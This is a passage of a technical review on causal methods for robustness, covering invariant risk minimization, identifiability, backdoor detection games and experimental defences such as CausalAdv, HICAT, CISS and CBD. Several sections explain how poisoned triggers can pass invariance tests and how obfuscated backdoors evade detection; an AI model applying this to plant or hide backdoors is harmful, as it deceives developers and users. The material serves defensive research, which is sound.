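Data gathered under different conditions can partly replace an experiment. In the cow and camel example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, 80% of the cows in one country might stand on grass and 90% in another. The link between grass and cows varies, so grass is probably not what makes an animal a cow. Pooling and shuffling the photographs from both countries would remove this evidence.

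The paper also gives a numerical example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ multiplies X₁ by 1 in both. The best linear prediction from X₂ multiplies X₂ by 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. A learner that must use the same multiplier in every environment will keep X₁ and drop X₂, even though X₂ predicts Y much more accurately in both.

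Invariant risk minimisation applies this idea to features that a network learns for itself. Let Φ be the part of the model that turns an input into features, w the classifier that turns the features into an answer, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. The method looks for

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ over all } \bar{w}, \text{ for every } e$$

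In words, one classifier must be the best possible for those features in every environment at once. This is hard to compute, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The penalty is large if multiplying all of the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would noticeably reduce the error in some environment. A model that relied on grass would be too confident in the first country and not confident enough in the second, so it would incur a penalty in both. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary errors.

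The main demonstration, Colored MNIST, uses handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that the researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A model that used only colour would therefore score 85% in training, assuming equal numbers from each environment, and 10% on the test. The results were:

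| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The method reduced training accuracy but avoided most of the damage from colour. Its test accuracy was still about six points below that of the grey-image model, so it had not completely removed the model's reliance on colour.

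This experiment suits the method well because it has a single shortcut whose strength differs between environments. Guo, Zhang and colleagues report in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that performance can fall dramatically when the shortcut is strongly correlated with the label. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems, and can do worse in new environments than ordinary training as a result.

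### How many environments it takes

The original paper on invariant risk minimization offered a guarantee for several environments, but only when both the features and the classifier are linear, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out more exactly when the method succeeds. In their model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, with environmental features, whose relation to the label changes between environments.

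If the mixing is linear, the number of environments must exceed the number of environmental features. With fewer, the best solution to the method's own objective relies on environmental features. A small example shows why. Suppose that grass and fences are the environmental features, and that their average amounts, measured from a neutral midpoint, are positive for cows and equally negative for camels:

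| | Grass | Fences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 |
| Second country | ±2 | ±1 | ±3 |

Each amount also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Neither grass nor fences has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does. A classifier using the sum is right 98.3% of the time in both countries, and the sum's best weight is the same in both, so the sum satisfies the condition. If the animal's shape averages ±1 with the same random variation, a classifier using only shape is right 84.1% of the time. The method would therefore favor a solution that includes the sum. In a third country where both relations are reversed, the sum classifier is right 1.7% of the time.

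A third training country where both features average ±2 would rule out this solution, because their sum there is ±4 and no other weighting of the two behaves the same in all three countries. But real photographs may contain hundreds of environmental features, and few developers have hundreds of suitably different sources.

When the mixing is not linear, even a large number of environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data and all the features elsewhere. It matches the ideal predictor on all but a tiny share of the training data, which shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. Its penalty is also tiny, so the two predictors score almost the same on the training objective. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained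 predictor on nearly all inputs, and if the correlations reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time.

This proves that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. Its structure nevertheless resembles that of a model with a backdoor.

### A planted mark that passes the invariance test

Comparing environments also offers little protection against an attacker who can poison the data in all of them. This follows from the definition in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, although the paper does not discuss poisoning.

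Suppose two countries each supply 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels, and an attacker adds a mark to ten typical camel pictures from each country and relabels them "cow". The mark then has the same relation to the label in both countries, so it passes the test that grass fails. Using the mark also reduces the training error, because the marked pictures look like camels but are labeled "cow". The method therefore favors a model that discards the grass and keeps the mark.

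An attacker who reaches only one country may do nearly as well. The definition compares the label's average only for feature values that occur in every environment, and the second country has no marked pictures to compare with those in the first. The only remaining difference is in the unmarked pictures, where "cow" makes up 50.5% of the labels in the first country and 50.0% in the second. That difference is far too small to notice in collections of this size.

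A second data source does help if the trigger also appears there with correct labels. If an attacker planted hats on cats, a clean collection that included dogs in hats could expose the shortcut. But an artificial mark will rarely appear in clean data.

The theory behind the method assumes this kind of tampering does not occur. It connects invariance to causation by assuming that environments differ only through interventions that leave the label's average dependence on its direct causes unchanged. An attacker who changes labels breaks that assumption. An attacker who instead keeps the true labels and adds the mark only to real cows makes the mark an effect of the label, with the same strength in every environment.

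### Recovering hidden variables from pictures

Causal representation learning is more ambitious than finding one stable predictor. It tries to recover the variables that produced the data, such as the animal and the lighting in a photo, from raw pixels. *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) describes a common approach that splits the learned features into causal and non-causal ones and treats a change of environment as an intervention on the non-causal ones.

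Such a method needs a proof that the hidden variables are identifiable, meaning that every model that fits the data perfectly contains the same variables, apart from harmless differences such as order or units. If they are not, the method could fit the data perfectly and still recover the wrong variables.

Locatello and colleagues proved a negative result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Suppose two independent variables determine each picture: the animal's size s and the brightness b, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now define

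$$u = \frac{s + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables u and v are also independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation. Because u and v determine s and b, a model that draws pictures from u and v produces exactly the same collection as one that draws them from s and b. But changing only the brightness changes both u and v. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) calls two such sets of variables entangled, because a change to one variable in the first set changes every variable in the second.

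The same trick works for independent variables with other smooth distributions. One can stretch each variable to follow a normal distribution, rotate the pair as above, and then undo the stretching. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even an infinite number of pictures would not be enough to identify the right set of variables.

The result applies to methods that must work for any way of generating pictures from independent variables. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the task may still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that favours the right answer. But the method must then rely on an assumption about that structure or on some supervision.

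### What a second environment adds, and how tampering can reverse it

An intervention can provide the missing information. Suppose a second set of pictures comes from a studio where controlled lighting halves the standard deviation of b and does not affect s. Size and brightness are still independent, but u and v now have a correlation of 0.6. Under the assumption that each new environment changes only one hidden variable and leaves the variables independent, the learner can reject u and v and keep s and b.

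Theorems about recovering hidden causes from interventions or several environments rely on differences of this kind. Their conditions vary, but they generally require enough distinct changes, limits on which variables each change affects, and pictures that contain enough information to recover the hidden variables. Many also restrict how those variables combine to form a picture. The problem is harder when the hidden variables cause one another than in this example, where they are independent.

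These conditions describe how the environments differ, so an attacker who alters an environment can use them to mislead the learner. Suppose the second set of pictures comes from the same conditions as the first, but the attacker withholds half of it. The withheld pictures are mostly ones in which size and brightness are far apart, chosen so that the standard deviation of v halves and u is unaffected. u and v are still independent, but s and b now have a correlation of 0.6. A learner that makes the same assumption as before will reject the true variables and keep the false ones, even though every picture it received is genuine.

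A theorem that allowed for corrupted data would therefore need another condition, such as a limit on the share of records an attacker can control, or one environment known to be clean. More environments are not enough if the attacker can shape them all.

### What a robust agent must have learned

The results so far concern what a learner can recover from data. Richens and Everitt instead asked what an agent must have learned if it performs well under many different conditions.

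The agent makes one decision and receives a numerical utility that depends on the decision and the agent's surroundings. Regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. Interventions change the conditions by replacing a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping "yes" and "no". Random mixtures of these interventions also count. The agent is told which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

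They proved that, in almost all environments where the best decision depends on the conditions, an agent's optimal decisions under every such change determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much an outcome varies but never its average.

The two variables A and B can illustrate the proof. An agent has to guess B without seeing either variable, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. A researcher announces that do(A = yes) will happen with probability p, and do(B = no) otherwise. If A causes B, then B is "yes" with probability 0.9p, so the agent should switch its guess from "no" to "yes" when p passes 0.556. If B causes A, or C causes both, the probability is only 0.5p, and the agent should never switch while p is below 1. The researcher can therefore learn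 whether A causes B by watching when the agent switches its guess. Having the agent guess A instead would distinguish the other two models.

If an agent is slightly worse than optimal, the model recovered from its behavior is slightly less accurate. With a regret of at most 0.05, the agent in this example might switch anywhere between 0.528 and 0.583. The researcher's estimate of the 90% would then fall between 86% and 95%. Richens and Everitt proved that, for small regrets, the largest possible error grows in proportion to the regret. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph.

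This is a strong result because it applies to any kind of agent, regardless of its training. It means that the agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a diagram of causes and effects, though the agent need not contain a recognisable diagram. However, the result requires the agent to be robust to a very large set of changes, covering every relevant variable, and few real systems have demonstrated anything close to that.

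The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its surroundings, which is reasonable for a classifier but not for a driver. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), appears from its title to relax this assumption.

### Why a causal model does not guarantee security

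A model that has learned the right causes may still be vulnerable to attack. Richens and Everitt proved a kind of converse to the theorem. Given a correct causal model that includes all common causes, one can work out the best decision after any known intervention, and small errors in the model lead to small regrets. But an attack can violate each of these conditions.

Attackers seldom disclose what they have changed. Suppose A causes B, and an agent with a perfect causal model guesses B from a sensor that displays A and is right 90% of the time. If an attacker secretly inverts the sensor, the agent is right only 10% of the time, although its model of A and B is still perfect. If the agent knew about the inversion, it would still be right 90% of the time.

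This example fits the theory because swapping "yes" and "no" is one of the allowed changes, and Richens and Everitt list adversarial robustness among the problems that interventions can represent. The agent fails because it has no information about the intervention. Attacks that withhold records fit less well because they create selection bias, which Richens and Everitt say is not naturally represented as an intervention.

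Poisoning can also make the causal model itself wrong. The guarantee for approximate models applies when the error in every probability is small, but a planted trigger might make the model assign a 99% probability to "cow" for a marked camel when the right probability is close to zero. A system may also have learned the right variables without basing its answers on them, as the networks trained on Waterbirds did.

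Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) say in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* that a study of robustness must specify what the model is robust against. A claim that a model is robust to a new hospital or a new landscape covers only some set of changes, and an attacker can look for a change outside that set.

### A game between attacker and defender

If causal knowledge does not prevent a backdoor, a defender might still detect one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible by means of a game:

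1. The attacker chooses an honest function f, which gives a yes-or-no answer to each input, and a distribution from which the inputs come.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, which gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which.

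Both functions must come from a class the defender knows, such as decision trees of a certain size. The defender can inspect the whole function and request random inputs along with the function's output for each. The defender never sees the training data, so the game covers attackers who edit a finished model as well as those who poison its training.

The defense works only if the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose any trigger, they could make the honest and backdoored functions look alike, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which. The hat attack exploits a similar symmetry between planted and natural features.

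How reliably a defender with unlimited computing power can win depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. If the dimension is d, the defender can win with a probability of about 1 minus a constant times dε, or one half, whichever is larger. Detection is therefore reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

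The defender relearns the function from many small samples, each small enough that it will probably miss all the altered inputs. The defender uses each sample to predict the answer to the suspicious input, then takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's own answer, the defender reports a backdoor. For a class of dimension 10 and an attacker who alters one input in 100,000, the bound in the proof gives a success rate of at least 99.8%.

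A rich class of functions is hard to defend because an attacker can alter a function without making it look unusual. If the class can produce every combination of answers on a million equally likely inputs, the attacker's best strategy is to flip the answer to just one of them. The resulting function is as ordinary as any other in the class, so inspecting it doesn't reveal the change. Large neural networks can fit a vast number of arbitrary answers, so for them this guarantee covers only alterations that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

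### Detection with limited computing power

The voting strategy can take too long to run, so Christiano and colleagues also considered efficient defenders, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, an efficient defender can detect backdoors in those functions by running the same vote with that algorithm. The converse does not hold. In a theoretical setting where programs can consult a shared random function, they constructed a class that an efficient defender can protect but no efficient algorithm can learn.

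Decision trees are a more natural case where detection is easier than learning. In a decision tree, an input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions on the suspicious input's path.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 paths and the attacker alters at most one input in a trillion. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths as the trigger. If those paths had fewer than 40 questions between them, more than one input in a trillion would follow both, so at least one of them must have 20 or more. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of following a path that long in the honest tree. A long path is strong evidence of a backdoor, and the defender can find one by running the tree once.

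The main negative result concerns Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a class that includes any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when it can see the full circuit and the trigger. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random and adds an exception for the trigger. Indistinguishability obfuscation then rewrites the circuit so that no efficient procedure can find the exception.

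An earlier negative result, cited by Christiano and colleagues, applies when the defender must judge a model without being given a suspicious input. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used digital signatures to build backdoors that no efficient test can detect in that setting. They also showed that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it, if the model's answers change smoothly with the input.

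Neither the positive nor the negative results apply directly to poisoned networks. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, which makes detection harder than in the game. But Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, although a trained network may be hard to interpret for other reasons. Their negative result also depends on what the defender can see. Anyone with the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger, and the researchers suggest that access to a model's training process and data might give a defender a similar advantage.

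## Experimental tests of causal defences

Several research teams have built defences on causal accounts of how attacks work. Their models usually resist attacks better than the models they compare them with, but this doesn't prove the causal account right. The attacks may have been too weak, especially if the researchers didn't try an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. The improvement may also have come from a part of the defence that isn't causal. An ablation, which removes one part and repeats the test, can help check this. Finally, a method may call some variables causes when nobody has shown that they are.

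### Training on attacked pictures

Most defences against small perturbations build on adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training picture and trains the model to label the attacked version correctly.

The earlier example with 400 faint features shows why this works. Shifting each feature by 0.2 cuts the accuracy of a classifier that adds them up from 97.7% to 2.3%. Suppose the pictures have one strong feature as well, such as the animal's shape, which averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only shape is right 84.1% of the time on ordinary pictures and 78.8% after the same shift. Of these two classifiers, ordinary training would select the one that uses the faint features, and adversarial training would select the one that uses shape.

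Adversarial training makes a model more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, and it needs no causal graph. A causal defence therefore has to improve on adversarial training to show that the causal part is useful.

### Content and style

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) proposed a causal graph for pictures and their labels. The content C, such as the animal, causes both the picture X and the label Y. The style S is every other cause of the picture and is independent of the content. The graph is S → X ← C → Y. The picture is a collider, which means style and content become correlated once the picture is fixed.

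Suppose, as a toy example, that content is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, style is +1 or −1 at random, and the picture records only their sum. A sum of 0 could come from either animal, but if we also know that the style is −1, the animal must be a cow. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks learn such associations between style and label, and that adversarial perturbations work by changing them.

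This account is incomplete. In the toy example, style is informative only because the sum doesn't reveal the animal. When a picture shows the animal clearly, the content is already known and style adds nothing, so the graph doesn't explain why a network would rely on style in clear photographs. The graph also doesn't cover the grass behind the cows, because it makes style and content independent, while grass and cows are correlated even before conditioning on the picture.

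CausalAdv trains a network to minimise

$$\text{CE}(h(X+E), Y) + \gamma\,\text{CE}(h(X), Y) + \lambda\left[\text{CE}(g(s(X+E)), Y) + \beta\,\text{CE}(g(s(X)), Y)\right]$$

Here E is the attacker's perturbation, h is the main classifier, s(X) is the style part of the network's features, and g is a second classifier that predicts the label from style. CE is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The terms in square brackets are new, and they train the style features to predict the label in both attacked and ordinary pictures. The aim is to keep an attack from changing the association between style and label much, not to remove the association.

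CausalAdv defines style as the combinations of the network's features that the main classifier's last layer doesn't use, plus some random noise. In a network with 512 features and ten labels, at least 502 independent combinations are left over. The method uses no knowledge of pictures to choose them, so if the classifier happened to ignore a camel's hump, the hump would count as style. Nobody has shown that style defined this way excludes causes.

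The main tests used ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. PGD, a standard attack, repeatedly moves every pixel a little in the direction that most increases the model's error. C&W works in a similar way but tries to raise the score of a wrong label above that of the correct one. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the model's answers to attacked and ordinary pictures. The table gives accuracy at the best point in training:

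| Training method | Ordinary images | PGD, 20 steps | C&W, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial training with the style terms | 80.4% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 53.6% | 51.4% |
| TRADES with the style terms | 81.2% | 54.6% | 53.0% |

Each pair of rows is an ablation, since only one of the two methods includes the style terms. Those terms improved results under attack by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points, but in the first pair they worsened results on ordinary images by 3.1 points.

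The method's derivation assumes that g is linear, but the figures in the table match those for a version with a non-linear g. With a linear g, the gain over adversarial training falls from 2.5 to 1.4 points under PGD and from 1.5 to 0.4 points under C&W.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which targeted the defence's whole training objective instead of the main classifier's error alone. Accuracy was 51.7%, almost the same as the 51.8% under ordinary PGD with 20 steps. But accuracy fell to 48.1% when they ran ordinary PGD for 100 steps. The 20-step attack had therefore missed some damaging perturbations, and the adaptive attack may have missed them too.

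The results with AutoAttack, a stronger and widely used combination of four attacks, are more convincing because the gains aren't just the result of using a weak attack. On a larger network, the style terms raised accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 51.6% for adversarial training and from 52.5% to 54.1% for TRADES.

### Noise as an instrument

*CausalAdv* models the picture as a collider, but in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) treat style as a confounder that affects both the picture and the prediction. They can't adjust for style because it hasn't been measured, so they use an instrumental variable. An instrument changes the supposed cause, is independent of the confounder, and affects the outcome only through that cause.

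For example, diet might confound the relation between exercise and weight. If a researcher sends gym vouchers to randomly chosen people, who gets one doesn't depend on diet. If the vouchers lead to two more hours of exercise a week and 1 kg of weight loss, the estimated effect is a loss of 0.5 kg for each extra weekly hour of exercise.

The method, CausalIB, adds random noise to a network's internal features and treats the noise as the voucher. It divides the change in the network's output by the amount of noise, then penalises the network if this ratio varies between noise samples.

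However, the outcome in this calculation is the network's own prediction. Adding noise to the features doesn't change the animal in the photograph or its correct label, so the ratio measures how sensitive the network is to that noise rather than what makes an animal a cow. The penalty makes that sensitivity more uniform, which could help against small perturbations even if the causal account were wrong.

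The results under PGD with 20 steps were:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck without the causal penalty | 41.8% | 4.0% |
| CausalIB | 53.7% | 14.1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 69.8% | 41.9% |

The information bottleneck is an older method that limits how much information the features retain about the input. The causal penalty improved it by 10 to 12 points. Adversarial training still did much better under attack, but it scored 5 to 7 points lower than CausalIB on ordinary images.

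The comparison may also overstate CausalIB's robustness. Hua and colleagues cite research suggesting that bottleneck methods like it suffer from gradient obfuscation, in which the gradients misdirect the attacker's search even though damaging perturbations still exist. Testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help show how much of the measured robustness is real.

### Discounting the background

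Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, treat the object in a picture as the cause of its label and the background as a possible shortcut. They start from UIAT, a method that makes two perturbed versions of each training picture, one that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and one that raises it. Training then pulls the model's output for the first version toward its output for the second.

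They found that the confidence-raising perturbations drew the model's attention away from the object and toward the background. But backgrounds can also be useful. When the researchers removed them from 50 pictures in each ImageNet category, accuracy fell considerably in some categories and hardly at all, or even rose, in others. They therefore wanted to discount the background only when it was misleading. Their method, HICAT, works as follows:

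1. A heat map from a separate, fixed network marks the parts of the picture that most influence that network's answer. HICAT treats these parts as the object.
2. The program replaces the object with noise and measures how this changes a helper network's confidence in the correct label.
3. A small network learns to predict a background score b from the picture. A score near 1 means that the background is harmless, and a score near −1 means that it misleads.
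4. During the main training, the program computes the model's label scores for the background of the confidence-raised picture. It multiplies them by (1 − b)/2 and subtracts them from the scores for the whole picture. It then pulls the answer for the attacked picture toward the result.

Another term pushes the whole picture's scores away from the direction of the background's scores, most strongly when b is close to zero.

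The formula for b has a weakness. If d is the helper network's confidence with the object minus its confidence without it, the formula simplifies to

$$b = \frac{d}{|d| + \xi}$$

where ξ is a constant that prevents division by zero. If ξ is small, b is close to 1 or −1 for almost any d. Suppose the helper network gives "cow" a probability of 95% for a cow on grass and 60% for the grass alone. Then d is 0.35 and b is close to 1, so HICAT treats the grass as harmless and subtracts almost nothing. Yet a 60% probability of "cow" for an empty field is strong evidence of a shortcut. The formula identifies the grass as misleading only if removing the cow raises the probability of "cow". The small network that predicts b may give less extreme scores, which would reduce the problem.

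HICAT still did better than the methods it was built on. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for the same type of network. DHAT, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, always subtracts the background's scores in full.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 52.2% | 29.0% | 40.2% |
| DHAT | 53.1% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| HICAT | 54.6% | 31.2% | 42.9% |

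Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also rose, from 82.9% with UIAT to 85.9% with HICAT. By contrast, CausalAdv's gains from adding its style terms to plain adversarial training came with a drop in ordinary accuracy.

One ablation gives good evidence that the background scores matter. Subtracting half of the background's scores for every picture gave 53.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 53.7% with a separate weight for each category and to 54.6% with a separate weight for each picture. A stricter control would shuffle the weights among the pictures, which would keep the same set of weights but remove any connection with the backgrounds.

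In another ablation, on a smaller network, switching on only the network that predicts b raised accuracy from 48.2% to 48.7%. According to the method's equations, b affects training only through the two terms that use it, and both were off, so this gain may be random variation between training runs. If so, the 0.6-point gains from adding b to either term could be random too. Using all the components raised accuracy to 50.3%, a gain that is harder to attribute to chance.

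Replacing the heat maps with better object masks from SAM, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.6% to 56.1%. This fits the claim that separating objects from backgrounds improves robustness. But SAM was trained on a large outside collection of images, so its masks also give HICAT information that a model trained only on CIFAR-10 lacks.

HICAT uses its extra networks only during training, so the finished model is an ordinary classifier. An attacker who can compute its gradients has no separate detector or filter to get past, so standard attacks are a reasonable test. Luo and colleagues ran some of these attacks for up to 500 steps, and HICAT remained more robust than the methods they compared it with.

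These attacks could change any pixel, including those of the object, so they don't show whether the model became more robust because it relied less on the background. Attacking the background and the object separately would test this more directly.

### A guarantee for text classifiers

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) motivates its defence, CISS, with an example from film reviews. Professional critics may use more jargon than amateurs and also give harsher reviews. Jargon then predicts a negative verdict, and an attacker might fool a classifier by adding jargon to a positive review. In the paper's causal graph, a variable N, such as the writer's style, is a common cause of the text X and the verdict Y. Back-door adjustment would average the predictions for professionals and amateurs, weighted by each group's share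 of the writers.

CISS has no information about who wrote each review. It converts the review into a list of numbers, runs the classifier on many copies of that list with random noise added, and averages the outputs. Zhao and colleagues interpret the noise as N and the averaging as back-door adjustment.

This procedure, randomised smoothing, provides a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the causal interpretation. Let p_A be the average probability of the most likely label and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the list of numbers by less than

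$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. If σ is 1 and the two probabilities are 97.7% and 2.3%, R is ½ × (2 + 2) = 2.

The guarantee also requires a limit on how far the attacker can move the numbers. A 100-word review with four synonyms for each word has 5¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10⁷⁰, which is too many to try, so CISS calculates the lowest and highest value each number could take after any allowed substitution. If there were four numbers and none could move by more than 0.5, the total movement would be at most √(4 × 0.5²) = 1. This is less than 2, so no allowed substitution could change the answer. During training, CISS penalises the model when the possible movement isn't safely below R.

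The researchers tested CISS on reviews from Yelp and the film site IMDB. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee. The last two columns show accuracy under ASCC, an attack that searches for the most damaging substitutions:

| Method | Yelp, certified | IMDB, certified | Yelp, attacked | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | none | none | 50.1% | 5.7% |
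| Interval bounds, small network | 83.8% | 68.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| SAFER | 80.6% | 69.2% | 80.6% | 69.2% |
| CISS | 90.6% | 76.5% | 91.7% | 78.3% |

The certified figures also cover adaptive attacks. Even an attacker who knows everything about CISS cannot use the listed substitutions to lower its accuracy below these figures, unless random sampling produced false guarantees, which has at most a 0.1% chance of happening for each review.

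The guarantee doesn't cover other changes. The researchers also paraphrased sentences or added, deleted and repeated words, then applied the word-substitution test to the altered reviews. CISS scored between 80.7% and 83.1% on Yelp and about 74% on IMDB, roughly 7 points above the next-best method. These results are encouraging, but other ways of rewriting the reviews could lower the scores further.

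The comparisons between CISS and the other methods don't isolate the benefit of the causal idea. CISS uses BERT, while the interval-bound method uses a much smaller network because its bounds become too loose to be useful with BERT. SAFER also uses BERT, but it replaces words at random instead of adding noise to an internal representation. Its lower scores therefore support adding noise to the representation, which doesn't require a causal graph.

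Ablations help explain why CISS works. Increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 4 left certified accuracy on Yelp between 90.1% and 90.5%, because the network that produces the numbers adapts its scale to the noise. This would be strange if the noise represented the real variation in writers' styles. By contrast, reducing the weight of the penalty for possible movement from 4 to 0.25 lowered certified accuracy from 90.5% to 73.4% on Yelp and from 75.3% to 48.1% on IMDB. The experiments show that directly penalising certification failures matters, but not that the model adjusts for any real confounder.

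### Separating a trigger from the rest

Poisoned training data require a different defence because the trigger is already in the examples the model learns from. The 2023 paper *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* modelled the attacker's choice as a common cause of image and label, and proposed Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD). CBD trains two models. The first learns the trigger. The second learns to classify images, and its training keeps its features independent of what the first has learned.

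With the marked camels, the first model should learn that the mark means "cow". The second model then has to avoid the mark and rely on the animals themselves. This works best if the first model learns little besides the trigger. If it also learned to recognise humps, the second model would lose a useful feature. If it missed the mark, nothing would stop the second model from learning it. Clean-label attacks could cause the first model to miss the mark, because models learn the triggers in these attacks more slowly.

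Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested CBD independently as part of a review of backdoor defences. They ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four types of network and three datasets. Their attacks included visible patches, faint patterns blended into the whole picture and a clean-label attack. The table shows average results on CIFAR-100 for CBD and for PDB, a non-causal defence that also works during training:

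| Training images poisoned | CBD: attack success | CBD: clean accuracy | PDB: attack success | PDB: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 44.1% | 0.7% | 71.6% |
| 0.5% | 30.4% | 48.0% | 34.3% | 64.6% |
| 1% | 46.0% | 59.9% | 36.7% | 64.8% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 46.4% | 22.0% | 62.2% |
| 20% | 37.8% | 40.6% | 20.7% | 60.5% |

CBD blocked more attacks than PDB at two of the poisoning rates and fewer at the other two. Its accuracy on clean images was 5 to 27 points lower throughout. Even when trained without poisoned images, CBD's models classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. The low accuracy would make sense if the second model lost useful features along with the trigger, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

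These results may underestimate CBD. Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each defence's published code and acknowledge that this probably disadvantaged several methods. The averages also exclude failed runs, so different rows may cover different combinations of attack and network. That could help explain why CBD's attack success rate falls from 46.0% to 13.2% and then rises to 37.8%.

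Results on other datasets show how much the choice of test matters. On MNIST, CBD was among the methods that often stopped attacks at low poisoning rates without losing much accuracy. On ImageNet, Metasift was the only defence that both stopped attacks and kept reasonable accuracy. Metasift inspects the training data before training begins and isn't based on a causal graph.

Defences are often tested on easy datasets. Of the 183 defence papers in the review, about 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used the full ImageNet. By the review's count, 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence, although the review's introduction says that researchers almost never test against such attackers. The count doesn't measure how strong those adaptive attacks were.

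The new experiments used five general attacks, none of them designed to defeat CBD. An attacker who knew how CBD works could look for a trigger that the first model would miss, so the figures in the table are not a worst case.

### Causal structure, regularisation and extra data

The best argument for causal defences is that their gains often persist in fair comparisons. CausalAdv and HICAT both beat closely related methods under AutoAttack, and HICAT did so on three datasets and several types of network. More accurate object masks improved HICAT, as its causal account predicts. Causal graphs may also help researchers think of useful methods, even if those methods work for other reasons.

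Much of the improvement could come from regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Adversarial training is prone to a form of this problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising but accuracy on attacked test pictures eventually falls.

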